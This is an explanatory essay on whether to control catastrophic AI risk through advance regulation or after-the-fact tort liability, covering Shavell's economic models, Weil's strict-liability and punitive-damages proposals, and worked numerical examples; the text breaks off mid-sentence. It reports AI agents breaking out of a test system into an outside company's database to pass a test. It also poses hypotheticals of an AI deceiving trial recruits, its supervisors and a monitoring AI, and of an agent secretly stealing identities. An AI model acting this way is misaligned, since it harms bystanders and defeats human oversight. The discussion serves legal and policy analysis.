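# Regulation before harm or liability after it for rare, catastrophic AI harms

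## What it means to regulate before harm or to pay after it

A government that wants to make a dangerous activity safer has two main legal tools. It can set rules that people must follow before any harm occurs (ex ante regulation), or it can make whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards (ex post liability). In 2026 the choice between the two for AI became a political dispute in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold the creators of AI liable (Bracken 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for binding rules like those for aircraft. Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to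 pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and repeated the demand in a Senate speech in early December (Giella 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

Cars and chemical plants raise the same choice between regulation before harm and liability after it. AI is a harder case because the worst harms that people in the industry take seriously are so large. Amodei mentions biological weapons that could threaten millions of people and, in extreme cases, AI systems whose misbehaviour threatens humanity. No company could pay for a million deaths, and after an extinction no one would be left to claim compensation.

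Regulation and liability both address externalities, which are costs of an activity that fall on people other than those who carry it out or buy from them. A commuter who drives to work pays for the fuel and gives up the time, so she takes both into account. But other people breathe most of her exhaust, and if she texts while driving, pedestrians bear much of the risk. Without regulation or liability, she will probably drive too much and too carelessly, because part of the harm falls on others.

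In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing some AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents hacked their way out of the test system and into the database of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. They did it to pass the test, according to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. OpenAI had no financial reason to budget for any losses to Hugging Face unless someone could make OpenAI pay for them.

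In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the law professor Gabriel Weil supports lawsuits on the grounds that a company that must pay for the harm it causes will take about as much care as it would if the harm were its own. He says liability suits concentrated harms, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. Exhaust fumes do a little damage to a great many people, few of whom lose enough to sue, so he thinks a tax on fuel or pollution works better there.

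### Suing after the harm

Most lawsuits over injuries are tort suits. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as running someone over, punching them, scratching their car or botching their operation. The person who sues is the plaintiff, and the person or company being sued is the defendant. In an ordinary case the plaintiff must show duty, breach, causation and damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an imaginary case that helps to explain them. Researchers at an AI company ask a new model to write a sophisticated computer worm, to find out whether it can. The worm gets through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines around the world.

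A plaintiff whose machine stopped working must show that the company owed her a duty of care. This is usually the easy part, because American courts hold that everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage. The duty does not come from a contract, so it does not matter that she never bought anything from the company.

The next element is breach, which means that the company failed to take reasonable care. A judge decides what the duty legally requires, and a jury normally decides whether the company met it. Courts treat the violation of a safety statute as strong and sometimes conclusive evidence of breach. They also give considerable weight to a failure to follow industry safety standards.

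Causation is often harder to prove. The plaintiff has to connect her loss to what the company did, and with AI that connection can be hard to see. If a thief uses a model to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI played a part. The harm must also have been foreseeable. When a third party deliberately misuses a product in a way the maker could not have foreseen, courts tend to treat the misuse as breaking the chain of causation. It is uncertain how they would apply this to AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues draw a comparison with gun manufacturers after mass shootings, whose liability the states have treated differently.

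Last, the plaintiff must show damage of a kind that courts recognise, chiefly bodily injury or harm to property, such as broken computers. Courts usually do not recognise interference in an election or a general decline in the reliability of what people read.

Several companies may contribute to the same harm, as when one trains a model, another adapts it to a particular task, and a third sells it to the public. Many American states apply joint and several liability, which lets the plaintiff collect the full damages from any one company she proves liable. That company can then try to recover the others' shares from them. In other states each company owes only its own share, so the victim loses the share of any company that can't pay. Courts have rarely had to apply these rules to general-purpose AI. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, still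 found few precedents on who owes damages when an AI agent goes wrong, or on how careful its developer has to be.

The four requirements describe negligence, which makes a defendant liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove a lack of care. Suppose a man keeps a tiger behind a double fence and inspects the locks every day, but the tiger escapes through a flaw in the steel that no inspection would have found. The neighbour it mauls has no claim under a negligence rule, but under strict liability the owner has to pay. Courts have long applied strict liability to keeping wild animals and to storing explosives in populated areas.

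Judges decide whether a new activity is "abnormally dangerous" enough for strict liability. They consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society, and how common it is. Frontier AI development could plausibly qualify, because only a handful of firms do it and the risks may be very large. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that it will qualify soon. Courts rarely extend strict liability to new activities, and they generally decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object after it leaves the manufacturer's hands.

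Product liability, the body of tort law on defective goods, combines strict liability with rules closer to negligence. American courts have mostly ruled that software by itself is not a product. European Union rules, by contrast, treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

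The distinction between negligence and strict liability matters more for AI than for tigers, because nobody is sure what reasonable care for AI would be. Weil says that even the leading companies do not really know how to build safe systems. A developer might therefore take every customary precaution, release a model that causes serious harm, and owe nothing under a negligence rule. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Weil's warning that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm, which would give it a reason to consider whether to release the model yet, as well as how carefully to do so.

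Two proposals now before Congress differ on whether developers must be at fault to be liable. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, which cover her actual loss and in theory leave her as well off as if she had never been injured. Lost wages are fairly easy to calculate, and juries set an amount for pain after hearing experts. Awards for a death, however, leave out most of what the life was worth to the person who lost it, according to Weil, so they are somewhat lower than the values government agencies use. An industry whose worst accidents would kill people would therefore pay less than the full value of the harm,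 even if it paid every award in full.

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish the defendant or deter others. Current American law generally requires malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits the size of punitive damages relative to the compensation. Weil wants to use them to charge companies for catastrophes they risked but happened to avoid.

### Rules before the harm

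Ex ante regulation ranges from reporting requirements to outright bans. The lightest form requires developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to tell the authorities about serious incidents, but leaves them free to build what they like. Amodei lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws of this kind that Anthropic supported.

A safety standard goes further and sets out what developers must do, such as how well they must protect a model against theft. Mandatory testing adds a check by someone other than the developer. Amodei now proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He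 compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety in the United States.

Under a licensing regime the developer must get permission before it starts, so a slow regulator delays the developer. A cap sets a limit, such as on the computing power used to train one model. The strictest measures are the pause and the ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a bill that contains both. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules in place.

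Companies pay fines after the event, as they do damages under liability, but a company owes a fine for breaking a rule, even if nobody was harmed, and owes damages only if somebody was. A regulator can therefore fine a developer for skipping a test years before the untested model hurts anyone, and for the largest harms that difference in timing is most of the argument for rules. A financial responsibility rule falls between regulation and liability. It requires a company to prove, by insurance, a bond or its own assets, that it could pay damages up to a set sum. The rule applies in advance, but its purpose is to make a later lawsuit worth bringing.

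Regulation and liability also work together. Breaking a rule helps a plaintiff prove negligence, but obeying every rule does not normally protect a company from suit unless the legislature has said that it does. Weil objects to safety rules only when they displace lawsuits, and he wants any new statute to include a savings clause stating that it leaves tort claims alone.

Some officials and investors present regulation and liability as rivals. David Sacks, until March the White House adviser on AI, told developers to stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, replies that a good argument for holding companies liable is not an argument against regulating them. He is right about the logic, but people still disagree about which tool to rely on more, and whether that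 changes as the possible harm grows.

### Three sizes of harm

A firm can pay for some harms. An insured developer with billions of dollars in revenue could settle with the owners of many broken computers. Weil believes liability policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. American agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules, so his interviewer, Daniel Filan, calculated that such a policy would cover about a thousand deaths.

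Other harms would bankrupt the firm. At the same rate, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a thousand times the limit of that policy, and the victims' families would collect a small fraction of what a court awarded them. Lawyers call a defendant with too few assets to pay judgment-proof. This weakens incentives before any disaster happens. Once the possible damages exceed everything a company has, it would pay nothing more for further victims, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid a disaster that kills a million people than one that kills a hundred thousand. Judges may also award less than the company could pay, since some regard "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability as unfair.

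Where the line falls depends on the firm. A $5 billion judgment that Google could absorb might bankrupt a start-up with an equally dangerous model. It also depends on how much cover insurers will sell. In the paper behind his proposal, Weil put the limit of insurable harm at $1 trillion, a hundred times what he thinks the market offers now, but he calls the real figure an open question.

The largest harms would leave no claimant or no court to hear the case. Extinction is the extreme example, but lawsuits would also be impossible if people survived and the legal system did not. The executives responsible would suffer too, which gives them some reason to be careful. Weil replies that fear for their own lives would not make them as careful as the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of all future civilisation would warrant.

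In this debate, "uninsurable risk" covers both harms that would bankrupt a firm and harms after which no court would remain to hear a claim. A near miss is a harm small enough to compensate, in circumstances that show a catastrophe could have followed. Much of the case for liability depends on near misses, because they may be a court's only chance to make a company pay for an uninsurable risk.

### Four positions

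Weil and others who put liability first would let developers work out how to make their systems safe and make them pay for the harm they cause. After a near miss, developers would also owe punitive damages to cover the catastrophe that might have happened. Van der Merwe and colleagues would rely mainly on standards and other binding requirements, with lawsuits as a supplement, because damages beyond what a company can pay add no deterrence. A third group would make insurance compulsory. Developers could not operate without proof that they can pay up to a set sum, and insurers would have reason to examine their precautions because the insurers' own money would be at stake. Advocates of a pause, such as Sanders and Casar, would stop the most dangerous development until a regulator has rules that could make it safe, and would never permit superintelligence.

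## The economic conditions that favour liability or regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory behind this choice in the 1980s, with hotel fires, collapsing dams and toxic chemicals in mind. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) names four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation will control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

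### Shavell's four conditions

Another 1983 paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, uses the example of a man who chops down a tree in his back garden. He can see which way the tree leans and how close it stands to his neighbour's garage. A government official can see neither, so a single rule for all trees would make some people take excessive precautions and let others take too few. If the man has to pay for any damage to the garage, he will use what he knows to decide how much care to take. Liability also removes the need to estimate harm in advance, as a government must when it sets a safety standard or a pollution tax. A court only has to measure the damage that happened.

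Regulators do better when the relevant facts are common knowledge or easy to find out. For example, everyone knows that speeding past a school is dangerous, and the right way to pasteurise milk is easy to look up. A government may also employ epidemiologists and ecologists whom a small firm could not afford.

A frontier developer knows far more than any official about how it trained its models and how they behaved in testing, which favours liability. But Shavell's argument requires the firm to know roughly how large the risk is, and people disagree about whether anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Firms may also consistently underestimate the danger, which makes liability work worse in an extension of Shavell's model where only the regulator knows some fact about the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that overconfidence is common in frontier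 AI because the industry is young and full of start-ups with optimistic founders. Trout works at a company that underwrites AI risks, so has a commercial interest in the subject.

A homeowner whose tree falls on a neighbour's garage can usually afford to repair it, but the owner of a dam that fails usually cannot afford to replace the town below.

Some firms could pay for the harm they cause but are never sued. Lung cancer, for example, may come from a workplace, medical X-rays or something else, and can appear decades after the exposure, so its cause is hard to prove. Other harms, such as those from exhaust fumes, are too small for each victim to sue over. Either way, the firm expects to pay for only part of the harm it does. Developers whose models help thieves may often be in this position.

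Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. If fear of lawsuits made everyone careful enough to prevent every accident, liability would cost nothing to run. This advantage matters less for frontier AI than for trees, because an agency would have few developers to inspect.

Shavell thought that the law already roughly followed these conditions. It leaves falling trees to the courts, and it regulates drugs, explosives and pollution while usually allowing lawsuits as well. He cautioned against reading too much into the match because interest groups also influence the choice. Frontier AI is an awkward case because its developers probably know the most about the risk, which favours liability, but could not pay for the worst outcomes, which favours regulation.

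### Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

Let x be the amount a firm spends on care each year, p(x) the probability of an accident, and h the harm the accident would do. More spending makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so it does best when the firm chooses the x that minimises

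x + p(x)h.

The combined cost of care and expected harm is lowest when one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. In symbols, −p′(x)h = 1, where x is spending on care, h is the size of the harm, and p′(x) is the change in the probability of harm per extra dollar, which is negative because care reduces that probability.

Suppose strict liability applies and the firm has assets worth w. If w is at least as large as h, the firm would pay for all of the harm, so its own costs are also x + p(x)h and it chooses the level of care that is best for society. The government does not have to know anything about the firm's technology for this to work. But if w is smaller than h, the firm can lose only w. It minimises

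x + p(x)w

and stops spending where −p′(x)w = 1. At that point a further dollar of care would prevent h/w dollars of harm, and the firm still does not spend it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000. In his model, people with few enough assets take no care at all.

Suppose an AI system could cause $100 billion of damage and its developer has $20 billion in assets. A better containment system would cost $300 million a year and cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 2% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $2 billion a year to $1 billion, so the benefit to society would far exceed the cost. But the developer could never pay more than $20 billion in damages, so its own expected payment would fall only from $400 million a year to $200 million. It would decline to spend $300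 million to save $200 million. The developer would need at least $30 billion in assets for the containment system to save it as much as it cost.

Victims may not sue, or may sue and lose. If q is the probability that they sue successfully, the firm expects to pay p(x) × q × w. With q at 50%, the containment system saves the developer only $100 million a year. In theory, a court could make up for this by raising the damages in the cases it does hear. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, shows that the right award is the harm divided by q, which here is $200 billion. That would make no difference to a developer with $20 billion, because the ordinary award would already take everything it had.

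Extinction reduces q to zero, so the expected payment, p(x) × 0 × w, is zero whether the firm has $20 billion or $20 trillion. Insurance and higher damages do not help. Suppose half of the disasters that the containment system would prevent are extinctions. Only the other half could cost the developer money, so even if a lawsuit were certain in those cases, the system would save the developer $100 million a year instead of $200 million. A precaution that helps only against extinction saves the firm nothing in damages, but liability can still encourage some protection against extinction when the same precaution also prevents smaller accidents. Trout expects efforts to reduce survivable catastrophes to reduce extinction risk too, to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

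Negligence works better than strict liability in this example if the courts would count the containment system as reasonable care and the victims would certainly sue. A developer without the system would expect to pay 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million a year. With the system, it would owe nothing even if the disaster happened, so it would buy the system to save the whole $400 million. Shavell proves more generally that firms start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability (here, $15 billion instead of $30 billion).

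This advantage depends on how likely a lawsuit is. If there is a 50% chance that nobody sues, the saving falls to $200 million, and the developer declines the precaution under negligence too. The firm also has to know in advance what the court will count as reasonable care, which no AI developer yet does.

The firm also decides whether to release the system, and negligence does worse on this decision. Suppose the system is worth $800 million a year, all of which goes to the developer, and containment is the only available precaution. Even with containment, society would bear $1 billion of expected harm and $300 million of safety spending, so it would be better off without the release. Under negligence, the developer buys containment, owes no damages and keeps $500 million. Under strict liability, it skips containment, expects to pay $400 million in damages and keeps the other $400 million.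 Since it profits under both rules, it releases the system either way.

A regulation requiring containment would not stop the release either. Shavell explains that safety rules do not make a firm pay for the harm that remains after it obeys them. The government could stop the release by refusing a licence or banning the system, but then officials would have to judge whether the benefits justified the risk.

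The government also cannot expect the developer to solve the problem by buying insurance. At a fair price, cover for the whole $100 billion would cost $2 billion a year, and four-fifths of that would pay for losses the developer would otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell finds that a firm indifferent to risk will never buy such a policy, and a firm that dislikes risk will buy it only if its assets are large enough. This is one reason to consider making cover compulsory. He also mentions the threat of prison, which can deter managers whose company has little money to lose, although prisons are expensive for society.

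### What AI developers could pay

Trout asked whether frontier developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, which is about the most insurance Trout thinks one company could buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets and revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the start-ups could not. Their assets were mainly algorithms, reputation and skilled staff, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and the staff can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. Trout was less sure about Anthropic and OpenAI. Their investors might provide the money, but might also take fright and try to sell.

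Trout's figures date from 2025, when OpenAI expected about $13 billion in revenue for the year. By the end of November 2026, its annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) had reached about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). But it still spends more than it earns, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). It therefore has no profits from which to pay damages, and would have to use its cash, sell what it could and ask its investors for the rest.

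A catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that rate, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion rather than $10 trillion. The table compares this total with some of the larger sums that might be available to pay it.

| Source of money | Amount | Deaths it would cover at $14.2 million each |
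|---|---|---|
| Most insurance one company could buy, in Trout's estimate | $20 billion | 1,400 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, November 2026 | $50 billion | 3,500 |
| OpenAI's valuation by investors, March 2025 | $300 billion | 21,000 |
| Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers | $1.1 trillion | 77,000 |
| The full bill | $14.2 trillion | 1,000,000 |

OpenAI would need 284 years of its current revenue to pay the full bill of $14.2 trillion, even if it had no expenses. Investors may value the company much more highly now than in March 2025, but even $3 trillion would cover only about 211,000 deaths, and nobody could sell the company for its full value just after it had killed a million people. Courts would award less than the official value of each death, but even a tenth of that value would bring the total to $1.42 trillion.

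Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and notes that someone might use AI to spread a more destructive virus.

Trout nevertheless doubts that inability to pay is the main problem with developers' incentives. The standard model assumes that a firm cares only about the money it has now and ignores future profits, the privileges it would lose in bankruptcy, and anything its managers value besides money. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times. Competition seems more important to Trout, because both men appear to believe that whoever builds human-level AI first will decide the future of humanity.

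Expected future profits can give a developer reason to prevent harms that would cost more than the cash it holds. A developer with $20 billion in the bank and a business worth $300 billion could raise the money to pay a $100 billion judgment, and would want to in order to keep the business. It would therefore count the full $1 billion a year that the containment system saves, and would buy the system. So the shortfall in the worked example may be smaller for a highly valued company than its bank balance suggests. But a $300 billion company is worth only about 2% of the bill for a million deaths, so nearly all of that harm would still fall on other people. Trout tested the developers against a $20 billion judgment, and the conclusion should not be extended to one 700 times larger.

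### When to use both

Most dangerous industries face both regulation and lawsuits, and economists have tried to explain when using both is better than choosing one. Shavell argues that each makes up for a weakness in the other. A regulator who cannot tell safe firms from dangerous ones has to set the same standard for all of them. Under liability, a firm that might escape a lawsuit or go bankrupt takes too little care.

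In his numerical example, each firm could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and only the firm knows how much. If the regulator acts alone, her best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care, which is the right amount for a firm that could cause the average harm of $55,000. Safer firms have to spend too much, and more dangerous firms spend too little.

If each firm has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone does better than the $86.12 standard alone, and using both does better still. When both are used, the best standard is $70, which affects only the few firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. The others spend more than $70 anyway because they fear a lawsuit. If assets fall to $70,000 and the chance of a suit to 65%, the standard should rise to $76. If assets are $60,000 and the chance of a suit is 50%, the threat of a lawsuit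 no longer leads any firm to spend more than the best standard requires, so the standard returns to $86.12 and liability adds nothing. Liability alone is ideal only when victims always sue and every firm can pay for the worst harm it could cause.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen reach a similar recommendation in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987; final version 1990) without assuming that firms run out of money. They consider a negligence rule where a firm does not know exactly how much care a court will demand. Extra care makes an accident less likely, and makes the court less likely to blame the firm if one happens. When the legal standard is fairly clear, as it is for driving, a little extra care takes the firm safely past it, so firms tend to be too careful. When the standard is very unclear, a little extra care hardly changes the court's likely verdict. The firm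 also does not count the full benefit of preventing accidents, because the court might excuse it whatever it does, so it takes too little care. The paper's example of an unclear standard was genetic engineering, which was new at the time, and AI is in much the same position now.

A minimum safety standard can help when firms are unsure how much care a court will require. Kolstad and colleagues assume that a court will never accept less care than the regulator requires, so when the regulator sets a minimum, the firm raises its estimate of what the court will require and takes more care than the minimum. They would therefore set the minimum below the ideal level of care, because a minimum at that level would lead firms to take too much. If firms are already too careful, any standard high enough to affect them makes matters worse. They recommend regulation alone when victims have no chance of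 winning a lawsuit, which they think could happen with a harm so new that people only suspect it of being catastrophic.

Schmitz was not satisfied with either explanation. Shavell's result depends on courts repeatedly failing to raise damages to make up for victims who do not sue. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, regulation alone could achieve the best outcome, so it is unclear why lawsuits are needed. Schmitz assumes that courts do raise damages by the right amount and that all firms have the same assets. Under those assumptions, a government should use liability or regulation, but never both. If firms have enough money, liability alone is better, because each firm takes exactly the right care against any harm it can pay for, and a minimum standard would only make the safest firms waste money. If firms have too little, the best standard requires more care than the threat of lawsuits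 would produce, so adding liability would not change what firms do.

Using both regulation and liability is worthwhile when some firms are much richer than others. A safety standard constrains poor firms, while the threat of lawsuits gives rich ones a reason to do more than the standard requires. Schmitz shows that the standard should then be lower than it would be without lawsuits. If regulators could set a different standard for each level of wealth, they would regulate only poor firms and leave rich ones to the courts, though Schmitz notes that this might violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. *Safety regulation vs. liability with heterogeneous probabilities of suit* applies a similar analysis to firms that differ in how easily they escape lawsuits. In that analysis, regulation works better than liability if the firms could all do similar amounts of harm and their chances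 of being sued vary enough.

Schmitz's case for using both liability and regulation applies to AI developers when an accident costs $20 billion, since Alphabet could pay and most start-ups could not. No developer could pay for a million deaths, so the theory favours regulation alone for harm on that scale. But in these economic models each firm could cause only one size of harm, whereas a real developer might cause anything from a small data leak to a pandemic. Lawsuits over leaks will still make developers more careful about leaks, and will also help to prevent a pandemic if the same precautions work against both, as strong protection against theft of the AI model might.

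Economic conditions also affect whether a company that obeys the rules should be safe from lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that uncertainty caused by court errors discourages firms from doing things that would benefit society. They propose that a firm that meets a safety standard should sometimes owe no damages and sometimes owe reduced damages. Their argument is strongest where society would gain from more of the activity. When a firm could cause far more harm than it could pay for, Shavell's analysis implies the opposite risk, that the firm will do too much of the activity. Exempting such a firm from liability would only slightly weaken its incentive to prevent the largest disasters, since the threat of a lawsuit gives it little incentive to begin with. The exemption would mostly remove its incentive to prevent harms it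 can afford to pay for, which is where liability works best.

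## The case for liability first, with punitive damages for losses no one could pay

Weil accepts the economists' point that ordinary damages do little to prevent a harm too large for any company to pay for. He would change the damages so that developers pay for a catastrophic risk before the catastrophe happens, rather than leave such harms to regulators. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes strict liability, punitive damages for near misses, and an insurance requirement that only a legislature could create. He was still advocating all three in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's notice of a talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

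### Making developers pay for the risks they take

Weil gave AXRP an example of the problem he wants to solve. A developer has a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a new system, for an expected gain of $50 billion, but the system also has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people come to about $114 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $114 billion. The expected loss is more than twice the developer's expected gain, even without counting people who would have been born later.

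*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) treats this gap between the developer's risk and everyone else's as the core problem of AI policy. Customers harmed by an AI product can take their business elsewhere, but bystanders have no business to withdraw, so without a legal duty to compensate them, the developer has little financial reason to consider them.

A tax could also make developers pay for the risks they create, and Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax. Carbon suits a tax because emissions are easy to measure and every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whoever emits it. Two AI systems of the same size may pose very different dangers, depending on how carefully their developers trained and tested them. A tax on size would charge the careful developer as much as the careless one. After a system has hurt someone, a court can examine the specific failure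 and make the company responsible pay. AI researchers call the extra cost of building a safe system the "alignment tax", and Weil wants liability to work as a larger "misalignment tax".

Weil also argues that a regulator can order companies to adopt a safety practice that already exists, but can't easily order them to discover a better one. He thinks this matters a great deal for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Suppose an engineer thinks of a new way to catch a model lying to the people who supervise it. Her company gains nothing by paying for the work under safety rules written before she thought of it, but under strict liability it saves money on every accident the method prevents. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) sees a similar weakness in approval systems such as the one for prescription drugs, because a company has much less reason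 to keep improving a product once the regulator has approved it.

He also thinks that rules sacrifice more of AI's benefits than liability does for the same gain in safety. Companies that expect to pay for accidents would mostly take the obviously worthwhile precautions without a rule. For other precautions, officials would have to guess at both the danger and the cost, and would make some rules too strict and others too lax.

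Liability also has a political advantage. Congress cannot decide how strict a safety rule should be without some view of how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree widely about that. A law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause does not require agreement, because the more harm AI does, the more they will pay. This is a good argument for ordinary damages, since a jury only has to assess injuries that happened. Punitive damages for near misses lose much of the advantage, because the jury has to estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

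Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil answers that a developer would still release any system whose benefits exceeded its risks. If AI has benefits that developers can't charge for, he would rather the government subsidised those benefits than let developers impose risks on others without paying for them.

All of this assumes that developers respond to money and have a realistic idea of the danger. Trout's doubts about how much money influences the heads of OpenAI and xAI apply here too. Weil concedes that an executive who dismisses the risk of catastrophe will not much fear having to pay for one, and relies on compulsory insurance so that someone more cautious also assesses the risk.

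### Why negligence is not enough

Weil doubts that negligence liability would make AI developers careful enough, partly because courts ask narrow questions about care. If a man driving alone in an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a heavy vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer used the standard safety techniques but not whether anyone should have built such a system given how little people understand about controlling it.

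Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives a hypothetical in which OpenAI runs all the usual tests on a model before releasing it, but a criminal gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. OpenAI would probably owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Product liability would not help much, even if a court agreed that an AI system was a product. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a single faulty item, such as one bad brake in a batch of a million, and the maker is liable for it however good its quality control was. AI models do not usually go wrong like that, because every copy is the same. Companies can avoid most warning defects by adding disclaimers. That leaves design defects, where the plaintiff generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented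 her injury. She can't show that if nobody knows how to build a safe version.

When California was considering an AI safety bill in 2024, Anthropic told lawmakers that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and this contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objected that best practices might not be good enough, citing Anthropic's description of AI safety as a "nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". If the best available safeguards could not stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, he would want the developer to wait for better ones, and strict liability gives it a reason to wait.

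Strict liability is also simpler for courts in one respect, because judges and juries do not have to work out what reasonable care means in a technical field. Hawthorne, a practising lawyer, raises the same difficulty in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, and questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents will harm bystanders. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, thinks courts could treat advanced AI as they already treat explosives. Weil agrees and calls this a modest step for judges, but he does not expect them to take it unless someone persuades them that the danger is real.

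A bill he helped to design in Rhode Island, SB 358, would take a narrower step. It would make the developer of an AI agent pay when a victim proves that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person did it. The victim would also have to prove that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. For example, a user might tell an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent might steal people's identities and hide what it is doing, so that even a careful user might never find out.

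The bill treats an AI agent rather like an employee. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Weil wrote that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had done the same, as eNCA reported in *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* Employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, but the law does not regard an AI system as a person who can commit a tort.

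Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off, because developers' liability insurance would duplicate cover that many people already have, and the extra cost might exceed the gain in safety. This objection is stronger for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, where preventing the harm matters much more than paying for it afterwards.

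In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) proposes that courts consider what kind of risk remains after precautions, who can reduce it, and who can insure it. An AI financial adviser fails this test, because its developer can neither prevent a market crash nor insure every customer against one. Developers can, however, reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, though nobody could insure all of it.

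Another reason to hesitate about strict liability is Shavell's finding that negligence can work better when a company has limited assets. But that finding assumes a court would recognise the right precaution, and Weil argues that the most valuable precautions for AI are often ones no court would recognise yet.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability by itself does nothing about uninsurable risks. Weil reasons that if nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, a court has to charge for the risk at some other time, ideally after a smaller accident that shows how dangerous the system was.

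He asks readers to imagine an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly. Instead of telling its supervisors, it recruits people through deception and coercion, and also deceives a second AI system that monitors it. The participants become seriously ill and sue, exposing what the system did. Perhaps the harm stopped there because the system's only goal was to finish this trial, or because it did not plan very far ahead. A similar system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something much worse, and the people who deployed this one could not have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way.

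Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of an uninsurable catastrophe, with an average loss of $1 trillion. The expected loss was

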